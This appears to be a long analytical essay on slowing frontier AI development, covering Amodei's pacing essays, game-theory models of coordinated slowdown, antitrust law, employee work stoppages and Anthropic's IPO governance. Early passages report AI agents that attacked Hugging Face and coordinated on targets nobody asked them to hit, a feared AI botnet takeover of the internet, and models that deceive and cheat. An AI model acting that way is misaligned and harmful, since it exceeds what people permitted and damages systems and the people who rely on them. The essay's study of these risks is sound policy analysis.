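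Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of AI models, not merely prepare to. One reason was that since about that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, which made progress drastically faster. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

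Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them how to prevent it. In terms of the acceptance condition, he thinks a month of delay now produces a larger d than it did in 2023. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, though a company can always find a reason to put off slowing down.

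His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

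Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. They take up some staff time and create some risk of leaks, a far smaller burden than delaying a model. The second step, slowing down, would be a greater burden, and Amodei made it dependent on other developers. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down equally, each keeps its place in the market and mainly loses the extra revenue that better models would have brought in sooner. In his essay, he is therefore expressing willingness to accept a smaller loss than Anthropic would bear by slowing down alone.

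Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk endorsed the idea but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

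Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The voluntary accord signed at the White House in September had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and general pacing of the frontier. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But by early December developers had announced no joint limit on the speed of their research, Amodei's law was still an outline, and the main new delay was Anthropic's own hold on frontier releases.

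In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei's approach is enough. Amodei argues that developers can make the risks of AI very small if they build it carefully and at the right pace. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without showing it, and that even the leading company's best practices are still badly inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, a modest slowdown could have real downsides and still achieve little.

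### Self-interest, regulatory capture and China

The Next Web quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's response to the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Some signatories do set the pace at their companies. They can reply that they explained in the letter why no company wants to stop alone, but that reply is good only if stopping alone would achieve little. A chief executive can also delay a model by a month without risking the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

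In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make companies careless. But he questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company benefits if its competitors stop trying to catch up. Amodei may still have been sincere, since a slowdown would both address his stated fears and help his company.

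Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Whether a pacing rule would have this effect depends on its design. If developers behind the frontier can continue at full speed, they can catch up with the leader. But if every developer must pay for the same evaluators and paperwork, a small company may go bankrupt while a large one can easily afford them. Large companies are not the only ones calling for rules. On 3 September, before Amodei's essay, sponsors of state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

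The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Amodei wants the United States to use its lead without losing it, by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and preventing the theft and copying of American models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

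Amodei's protections also make the third step of his plan harder. Chinese critics called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI. A government that sees export controls as an attack has little reason to trust a request to slow down together from the country that imposes them. The July signatories avoided this conflict by asking for an international effort without setting terms or mentioning export controls.

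### When each firm will slow only if the other does

Axios described the position of AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game is similar, but what would persuade companies to slow down depends on which game they are in. In the table, two firms, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, in invented units that include each firm's own losses from a catastrophe.

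| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| A races | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms prefer slowing together, which gives each of them 3, to racing together, which gives each of them 1. Neither wants to slow while the other races, because the firm that slows would get 0. The firm that races would get x.

If x is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so each firm would break an agreement even if it were certain the other would keep it. If x is 2, the game is an assurance game. A firm that is sure its rival will slow prefers to slow too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. If A believes B will slow with probability p, A expects 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing, so it slows if p is greater than one half.

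Firms in an assurance game mainly need trustworthy information about each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating. If outside evaluators would have a 50% chance of catching a firm that cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2 to make cheating worse than the payoff of 3 the firm gets by keeping the agreement.

The end of a rival's restraint can serve as the penalty. Suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma every quarter, and a firm that discovers cheating races forever afterwards. A cheat gains 1 in every quarter until the rival finds out, and then loses 2 in every later quarter. If a firm values the next quarter at δ times the current one, and cheating stays hidden for n quarters, keeping the agreement is at least as good when:

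δⁿ ≥ 1/3

If a firm values each quarter at 90% of the one before (δ = 0.9), the agreement holds as long as cheating stays hidden for no more than ten quarters. That limit falls to three quarters if δ is 0.7. A firm that expects the race to end soon cares less about later quarters, so its δ is low and its rivals have to detect cheating quickly for the agreement to hold.

Amodei and Altman have both said in effect that they would slow down if others did. That would be true in an assurance game and false in a prisoner's dilemma, but an executive has a reason to say it in either case, so outsiders cannot tell from these statements which game the companies are playing. Executives who sincerely believe in a large risk of catastrophe are more likely to be in an assurance game, because they see a smaller payoff from racing alone when a firm that does so can still cause a disaster that destroys it.

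Some companies may not prefer a joint slowdown. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each, before accounting for the danger, and two who always develop safely earn 59 each. Game theorists call this kind of game a deadlock. The unsafe players also risk losing everything. If the chance of that is more than about 13%, their expected payoff falls below 59 and they would be better off if both developed safely. An executive who puts the chance at 5% would reject an agreement that one who puts it at 20% would want. Disagreement about the size of the risk can therefore prevent a slowdown even when everyone is honest.

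Companies can also write down in advance the conditions under which they would slow down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has not announced that any does. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop the relevant work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers, once notified, stop similar work until they have adequate safeguards. A test result is easier to check than whether a rival is safety-conscious, though the developers would still have to agree on the tests.

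### A model in which firms can pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Before a disaster, firm i earns:

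profit = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

Aᵢ is the firm's own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose two equally capable firms start exactly level with safety. If both pace themselves at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster can happen at any time with hazard λ, which is a constant here for simplicity. As multiples of current profit, the two strategies are worth:

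pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing together is worth more than racing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival continues to take business from it. When λ is between these two values, each firm is willing to slow down if the other does but not otherwise. Racing and pacing are then both stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in an assurance game.

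The table uses the profit and discount parameters from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5). The last column shows how long a firm could hide its progress from its rival without making joint pacing unstable.

| Hazard λ | Racing together | Pacing together | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing | None |
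| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, so the lags only show how much more secrecy the firms can tolerate as the danger grows. When λ is 0.6, pacing is barely better than racing, and even a short head start makes cheating worthwhile. When λ is 0.9, cheating is also more dangerous for the firm that cheats, so the agreement holds with a lag almost seven times as long.

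Faster safety research also helps firms pace themselves, because they can develop more quickly without getting ahead of it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of hazards in which both outcomes are stable falls from 0.5–1 to 0.2–0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms could then sustain joint pacing, which they couldn't before. A company that pays for safety research and shares the results may therefore also make its rivals more willing to slow down.

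If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to let the other catch up. The leader may pause completely while the follower races, and then both continue at the speed at which safety advances. In the model, a leader accepts this only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would last too long. This is a reason to start coordinating early. The need to let the follower catch up also conflicts with the hope that a company can join a slowdown and keep its lead, unless the rivals agree to preserve the gap.

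The danger influences firms' choices much more in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's race, where the winner takes nearly everything. Their firms earn profits continuously, watch each other and can change speed at any time, so a firm that holds back can persuade the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy than *Racing to the Precipice* does. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams take more risks when they know each other's strength, but its teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what they later discover. If firms can respond, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency lets them punish cheating. But the newer model has only two firms, assumes they agree about the hazard, and has safety knowledge grow at the same rate whatever they spend on it. The real industry has at least five American developers and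 several Chinese ones, and their executives disagree strongly about the danger.

### What embedded evaluators could verify

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. For example, they could have seen Anthropic's Mythos models during training, weeks before the public learned of them through a leak. Amodei says evaluators can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

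To police a joint slowdown, the evaluators would have to check how much computing power each company uses for research and how capable its unreleased models are, as well as its safety practices. They would also have to tell each company whether its rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing how the rivals' models work. An organisation with staff inside several companies could compare them directly, which would make its reports more useful to each.

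Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can limit what evaluators see or ask them to leave, although their sudden departure would warn the other companies. Evaluators can report only on companies that admit them, so a pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI gives neither company any information about xAI or a Chinese developer. This is partly why Amodei wants governments to make evaluators compulsory.

### Antitrust law

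Even companies that trusted one another could violate antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

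Under antitrust law, courts usually treat an agreement on a common standard, such as requiring models to pass a security test before release, more leniently than an agreement to limit output, such as releasing nothing before June. A pacing agreement worth having would probably look more like a limit on output, because limiting the rate of progress restricts what companies can sell. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July letter.

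Agreements between companies to slow down together raise legitimate antitrust concerns. The companies can spend less on research and keep charging for old models, and customers would struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Government supervision would reduce this danger. Congress could require a slowdown or exempt agreements from antitrust law if they meet certain conditions. The Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

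Antitrust law allows companies to jointly ask the government for rules, which is all the July signatories did. It also allows any company to slow down alone or let evaluators in. It can explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have no joint schedule, but not why either released a particular model.

### A conditional work stoppage

Employees already have some influence when they choose an employer. In his second essay, Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Recruits also give up nothing by doing this, so it probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy.

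A conditional work stoppage would require more of employees, who would promise to stop work if at least N people at each frontier developer made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop until every company reached that threshold, so no researcher would lose pay alone and no company would have to halt work while its rivals continued.

N is difficult to choose. On the first evening of the July letter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have met a threshold of 190 signatures, but Meta would not. A threshold of 50 would have included Meta, but 50 people are only about 0.5% of OpenAI's staff and could hardly slow it unless they ran its most important projects. Two hundred people would be 3.6% of Anthropic's staff and 1.9% of OpenAI's, so losing that many would probably hurt Anthropic more. If the organisers included xAI, which had no prominent signatories, its employees could prevent the stoppage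 by not joining. Signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work, so the July totals are close to the most that organisers could expect.

The threshold also leaves employees with a reason to let others make the sacrifice. Suppose a successful stoppage costs each participant $60,000 in pay and share value, and lowers everyone's own chance of dying by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 at Jones's valuation. An employee's promise then has one of three results:

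| Other people who promise at the employee's company | Effect of joining them |
|---|---|
| Fewer than N − 1 | Nothing, because the stoppage does not happen |
| Exactly N − 1 | A gain of $40,000, because the promise makes the stoppage happen |
| N or more | A loss of $60,000, because it would have happened anyway |

The example assumes that the other companies have reached their thresholds and that extra participants do not make the stoppage more effective. Given that at least N − 1 others promise, a selfish employee gains by joining only if the chance that exactly N − 1 do so is above 60%. The chance is unlikely to be that high when hundreds of people are deciding. The threshold protects people from acting alone, but the stoppage still depends on employees who care about others or feel bound to do their share.

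Employees who stopped work could more easily demand a specific, checkable concession as a condition for returning, such as full access for evaluators at every company, than a general promise to slow down. Their legal protection is uncertain, because American labour law mainly covers disputes about pay and working conditions and often excludes managers.

Employees' bargaining power may not last. Anthropic said in September that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. If AI takes over more of the work, which employees warned about in July, a stoppage by human researchers will delay the next model less.

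## Anthropic's stock market listing and control of safety decisions

Employees who stop work are trying to influence whoever controls the company. Anthropic had to describe who controls it when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish a prospectus on their finances, risks and voting rules. The listing also means that thousands of new shareholders would share the cost of any future delay.

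The offering raised a record $81.3 billion from 980 million shares sold at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, or $1.1 trillion without them. The seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares each, and the company received nearly all the rest of the money. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. They had fallen as low as about $73 by 27 November, according to the German finance site onvista.

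### What Anthropic told investors

In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the public benefit at shareholders' expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a shareholder who received this one will find it harder to complain about a delay. The wording does not show how often Anthropic expects to make such decisions.

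In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its commitments would then have cost it money before it delayed anything. The final price was above the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed, so there is no sign of a large discount, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same business.

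Anthropic also told investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" at the company. If that were always true, safety would cost shareholders nothing and the warnings would be unnecessary. The claim and the warnings are consistent only if some, but not all, safety work pays for itself, and investors have no way to tell how much does.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and no sign that the company would slow down without the rest of the industry. In his reading, the central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In his September essay, Amodei had given the same process as a reason to slow down. A company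 has reasons to sound normal to investors and principled to the public, but misleading investors carries legal risk, so the prospectus is probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than its public statements.

Recent sales show why Anthropic wants to release new models often. Revenue rose by about 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $16.96 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he notes that summer may also be a slow season. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, but if a few months of weaker models can slow growth this much, a six-month delay could be expensive.

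### Computing bills that continue during a delay

Anthropic must also pay for computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell. Reported totals range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because the reports count different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure commitments made since the end of 2025 |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements for the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel |
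| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all computing commitments, from the October filing |
| About $900 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, with more than $450 billion due by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045 |

The smaller totals are probably parts of the larger ones. In one place $450 billion refers to cloud agreements alone, and in another it refers to everything due by 2030. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives the breakdown by due date, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* gives the combined $900 billion.

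Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Google and Amazon would therefore still collect these payments during a delay, partly offsetting their losses as shareholders.

Anthropic must pay more than $70 billion within a year, about 86% of its annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. But it held $131.7 billion in June and has since raised roughly $105 billion, before fees, from the offering and the private sale. That money would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue. A six-month delay would therefore not bankrupt the company, and the listing made such a delay easier to afford.

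A long slowdown would be much harder. If the first $70 billion is part of the $450 billion due by 2030, the remaining payments average about $120 billion a year. Anthropic cannot cover that for long from its savings and current revenue, because it also has to pay staff and other costs. The resulting pressure to keep growing for years is a stronger argument against lasting limits on progress than against delaying one model.

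### How the votes are divided

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may delay a model to benefit the public, but they do not have to. Delaware courts will generally uphold the balance directors strike between shareholders and the public if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the matter and made a decision a sensible person could approve. Whether Anthropic delays a model therefore depends more on who its directors are than on its legal form.

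Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* and Mowshowitz describe.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders run together | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
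| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can direct all 50.1%. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in proportion to how everyone else votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founders also have about 11% of the votes through their own Class A shares, so together they have about 61% on general matters when they agree, although they own about a tenth of the company. New shares cannot dilute the 50.1%, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported, citing CNBC.

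The trust has five trustee seats and elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on this committee.

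The trust had a clearer majority in earlier descriptions. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors and was due to elect three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The Legal 500 found that Anthropic added the Class F share to the prospectus after the first confidential draft, so the founders gained this power while they were preparing to list. Anthropic justified it by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

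The trustees' power has another limit. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz, the terms of the listing let the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing has hardly any say, however many shares they own.

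How secure this leaves the trust depends on how large a majority is required, with two thirds and 85% used here as illustrations. If votes counted as they do on general matters, united founders would need about 5 percentage points from others to reach two thirds, so a small group of loyal employees could decide the outcome. To reach 85%, the founders would need about 24 points and would have to convince people well beyond their own circle.

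### Who could impose a six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and its safety tests are ambiguous. Over six months, it would earn about $34 billion at the rate of the third quarter. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's flagship, a six-month delay costs $1.7 billion in revenue. The shareholders could lose much more, because the price of a fast-growing company depends mostly on profits it has yet to make. A 5% fall in the share price would cost them about $75 billion. (Both percentages are invented.)

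Suppose first that the trustees want the delay and the founders oppose it. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or order Anthropic to wait, so they have to act through the board. Their three directors vote for the delay and the founders' three vote against it, so the seventh director decides. If the seventh sides with the founders, the delay fails. The trustees could replace their own three directors, but that would not change the result, and they cannot replace the seventh without the committee's consent.

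If the seventh director sides with the trustees, the board can order the delay, and it could dismiss a chief executive who refused to comply. The founders would then have to accept the decision, win over enough employees to overrule the trust, or threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders might attract similar support. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen there.

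Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees could also veto risky steps that Anthropic justifies mainly by pointing to its rivals. The founders could avoid this veto by arguing that the model is safe enough regardless of what rivals do, and the board can change the policy.

Now suppose the founders want the delay and the trustees think it would withhold a useful medical tool for no good reason. Amodei could keep the model inside the company. To force a release, the trustees would need the votes of all three of their directors and the seventh director, whom the founders had accepted. Outside shareholders could vote against the founders' directors but would lose. They could sue, but Delaware law gives the directors wide discretion, and Anthropic had warned them before they bought their shares. Their most practical option would be to sell.

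The founders can therefore impose a six-month delay on shareholders almost at will. The trust can do so only with the help of a director acceptable to the founders, and only if the founders and staff do not revolt. This assumes that directors vote with whoever chose them, but all seven owe the same legal duties, and a director chosen by the founders might find the trustees' evidence convincing.

### What the founders' pledge changes

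The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. After the offering they together held about 1.67 billion shares, including options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. At $83 a share, their holdings were worth about $139 billion and the pledge about $111 billion, which would leave each founder with about $4 billion. At $73 a share, the low of late November, the pledge was worth about $13 billion less.

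A pledge weakens the founders' private reason to avoid delays, because charities would bear most of any fall in the share price. How much it weakens their overall motive depends on how they value the donations. If a founder's shares are worth W and a delay reduces their price by a fraction x, the loss as the founder feels it is:

loss = x × W × (0.2 + 0.8g)

Here g is the value the founder places on a donated dollar relative to a dollar kept. If W is $19.8 billion and the price falls 5%, a founder who doesn't care about the donations (g = 0) feels a loss of about $0.2 billion. A founder who values them as much as private spending (g = 1) feels the whole loss of about $1 billion, as if there were no pledge. For someone who will have $4 billion left in any case, g may well be above one, because another dollar of private spending is worth very little to them.

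The wish to give can therefore be a reason to oppose a delay, but usually a weak one. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce the seven founders' donations by about $5.6 billion. If charities could save a life for every $5,000, roughly what the cheapest health programmes achieve on a small scale, that money would save about 1.1 million people. A delay would save as many on average if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by 0.014 percentage points. The three months of testing in the first example lowered it by 0.05 points, even after rivals had undone half the benefit. A founder who counts every life equally should therefore prefer that testing, even though it would reduce donations.

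The comparison reverses if rivals undo nearly all of the benefit. A founder might also expect to reduce the risk more by funding safety research than by delaying a model, and would then want a high share price for the sake of safety. This argument could be right, but it is convenient for someone whose company, influence and reputation all grow with the share price. The pledge also does not weaken the desire to win the race.

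Most of the shares have been promised to charity but not yet given. Donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already committed to charity, own about 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei votes, less than 2% of his total. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stock was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, and the gift dilutes every shareholder's holdings. It costs shareholders much more than most of the delays discussed so far, but it pays for charity and doesn't make Anthropic's models safer.

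### Employees' shares and the lock-up

An employee who keeps all their shares bears the full loss if the price falls. If the shares are worth $5 million, a 5% fall costs the employee $250,000, perhaps a year's pay. A founder who honours the pledge would lose about $200 million of private wealth in the same fall but would still be very rich, so the employee may have the stronger personal reason to object to a delay.

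The timing also matters because a lock-up stops employees and early investors from selling most of their shares immediately. The table combines the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which dates from before the offering was enlarged, with reports from Gulf News and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

| Date | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
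| 19 November 2026 | Employees may sell 10% of their shares |
| From 15 December 2026 | Smaller holders begin to sell in stages |
| After the annual results for 2026 | Employees may sell another 35%, and up to 1.7 billion shares become available in total |
| After the results for early 2027, or by 17 May 2027 | Up to 3 billion more shares become available |
| November 2027 | The founders may sell most of their stock |

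Anthropic announced its hold on new frontier releases on 30 November, after the first of these dates but before the ones when more shares can be sold. Employees who need money in spring 2027 lose if the price is low then, even if it recovers by autumn. The founders have to keep most of their shares until November, so a temporary fall costs them little. The lock-up therefore gives the decision-makers more reason than their staff to be patient.

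After the first two opportunities to sell shares, most employees will have to use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, price and date of a sale in advance. Mint reported a 60-day waiting period for many of them. An employee who learns that a dangerous test result will delay a model therefore cannot quickly sell before the public finds out. This should make it easier for executives to discuss such results openly with staff, which could be good for safety. But employees who have already scheduled their sales have a reason to hope that the bad news comes out after those sales.

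### OpenAI's foundation and its postponed listing

OpenAI divides control differently. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. After the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety.

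In the example of the six-month delay, this committee could order OpenAI to wait without winning over a seventh director or changing the board. On paper, that is a stronger power than any the Anthropic trust has. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the structure began, so they would largely be supervising themselves. Unlike the trust, the foundation also has a financial interest in the company. If it still owned 26% at the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% fall in the company's value would cost it about $16 billion that it could otherwise give away. The staff could also revolt, as they did in 2023.

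OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap. Altman said it had postponed the listing to address safety concerns, Business Today reported. The delay means staff and investors must wait longer to sell their shares on the open market. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Technology shares were falling in November, and on the day before Anthropic's debut, eight of the year's ten largest American listings were trading below their offer prices, according to Gulf News. So Altman's explanation doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up a good opportunity for the sake of safety.

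### Protection for safety or for the founders

The best argument for Anthropic's arrangements is that ordinary shareholders would probably resist paying for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Under ordinary voting rules, they could vote out directors who kept delaying models, or sell the company to a less careful owner. The founders' votes prevent both. The founders have also accepted costs before, when they held back the first Claude in 2022 and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

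But the founders can also use the same votes to develop AI faster. The share structure doesn't set a minimum for safety research or require a pause at any level of danger. Safety research received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the week the company measured. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. The executives the trust is meant to restrain help choose who holds the deciding seat on the board.

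Outside shareholders sometimes want more caution than management does. At Meta, where Zuckerberg controls the votes, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about the issue, The Straits Times reported. Secure control protected Meta's management from these investors, and it could do the same for Anthropic's founders if they became less careful than their shareholders.

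The evidence fits the narrower claim that the structure protects the founders' judgment, which helps safety as long as that judgment is good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's hold of 30 November was an early test, which the founders passed in that they imposed a delay on new shareholders within two weeks. Nobody has yet seen the harder case, in which the trustees want to wait and the founders do not.

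The founders' special share has no expiry date, but it disappears once most of them have left. The trust would then have the greatest influence over the company. Mowshowitz doubts the trust is suited to overseeing dangerous AI, because it looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Such trustees may judge management well but still depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

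Anthropic could strengthen the trust now by letting it choose the seventh director on its own or halt a release directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If the founders expected the trustees to make good decisions, they would give up little by agreeing to this. The founders may have kept the final decision because they fear that trustees with less technical knowledge would stop the wrong model, or because they want to be able to continue when the trustees would rather wait.
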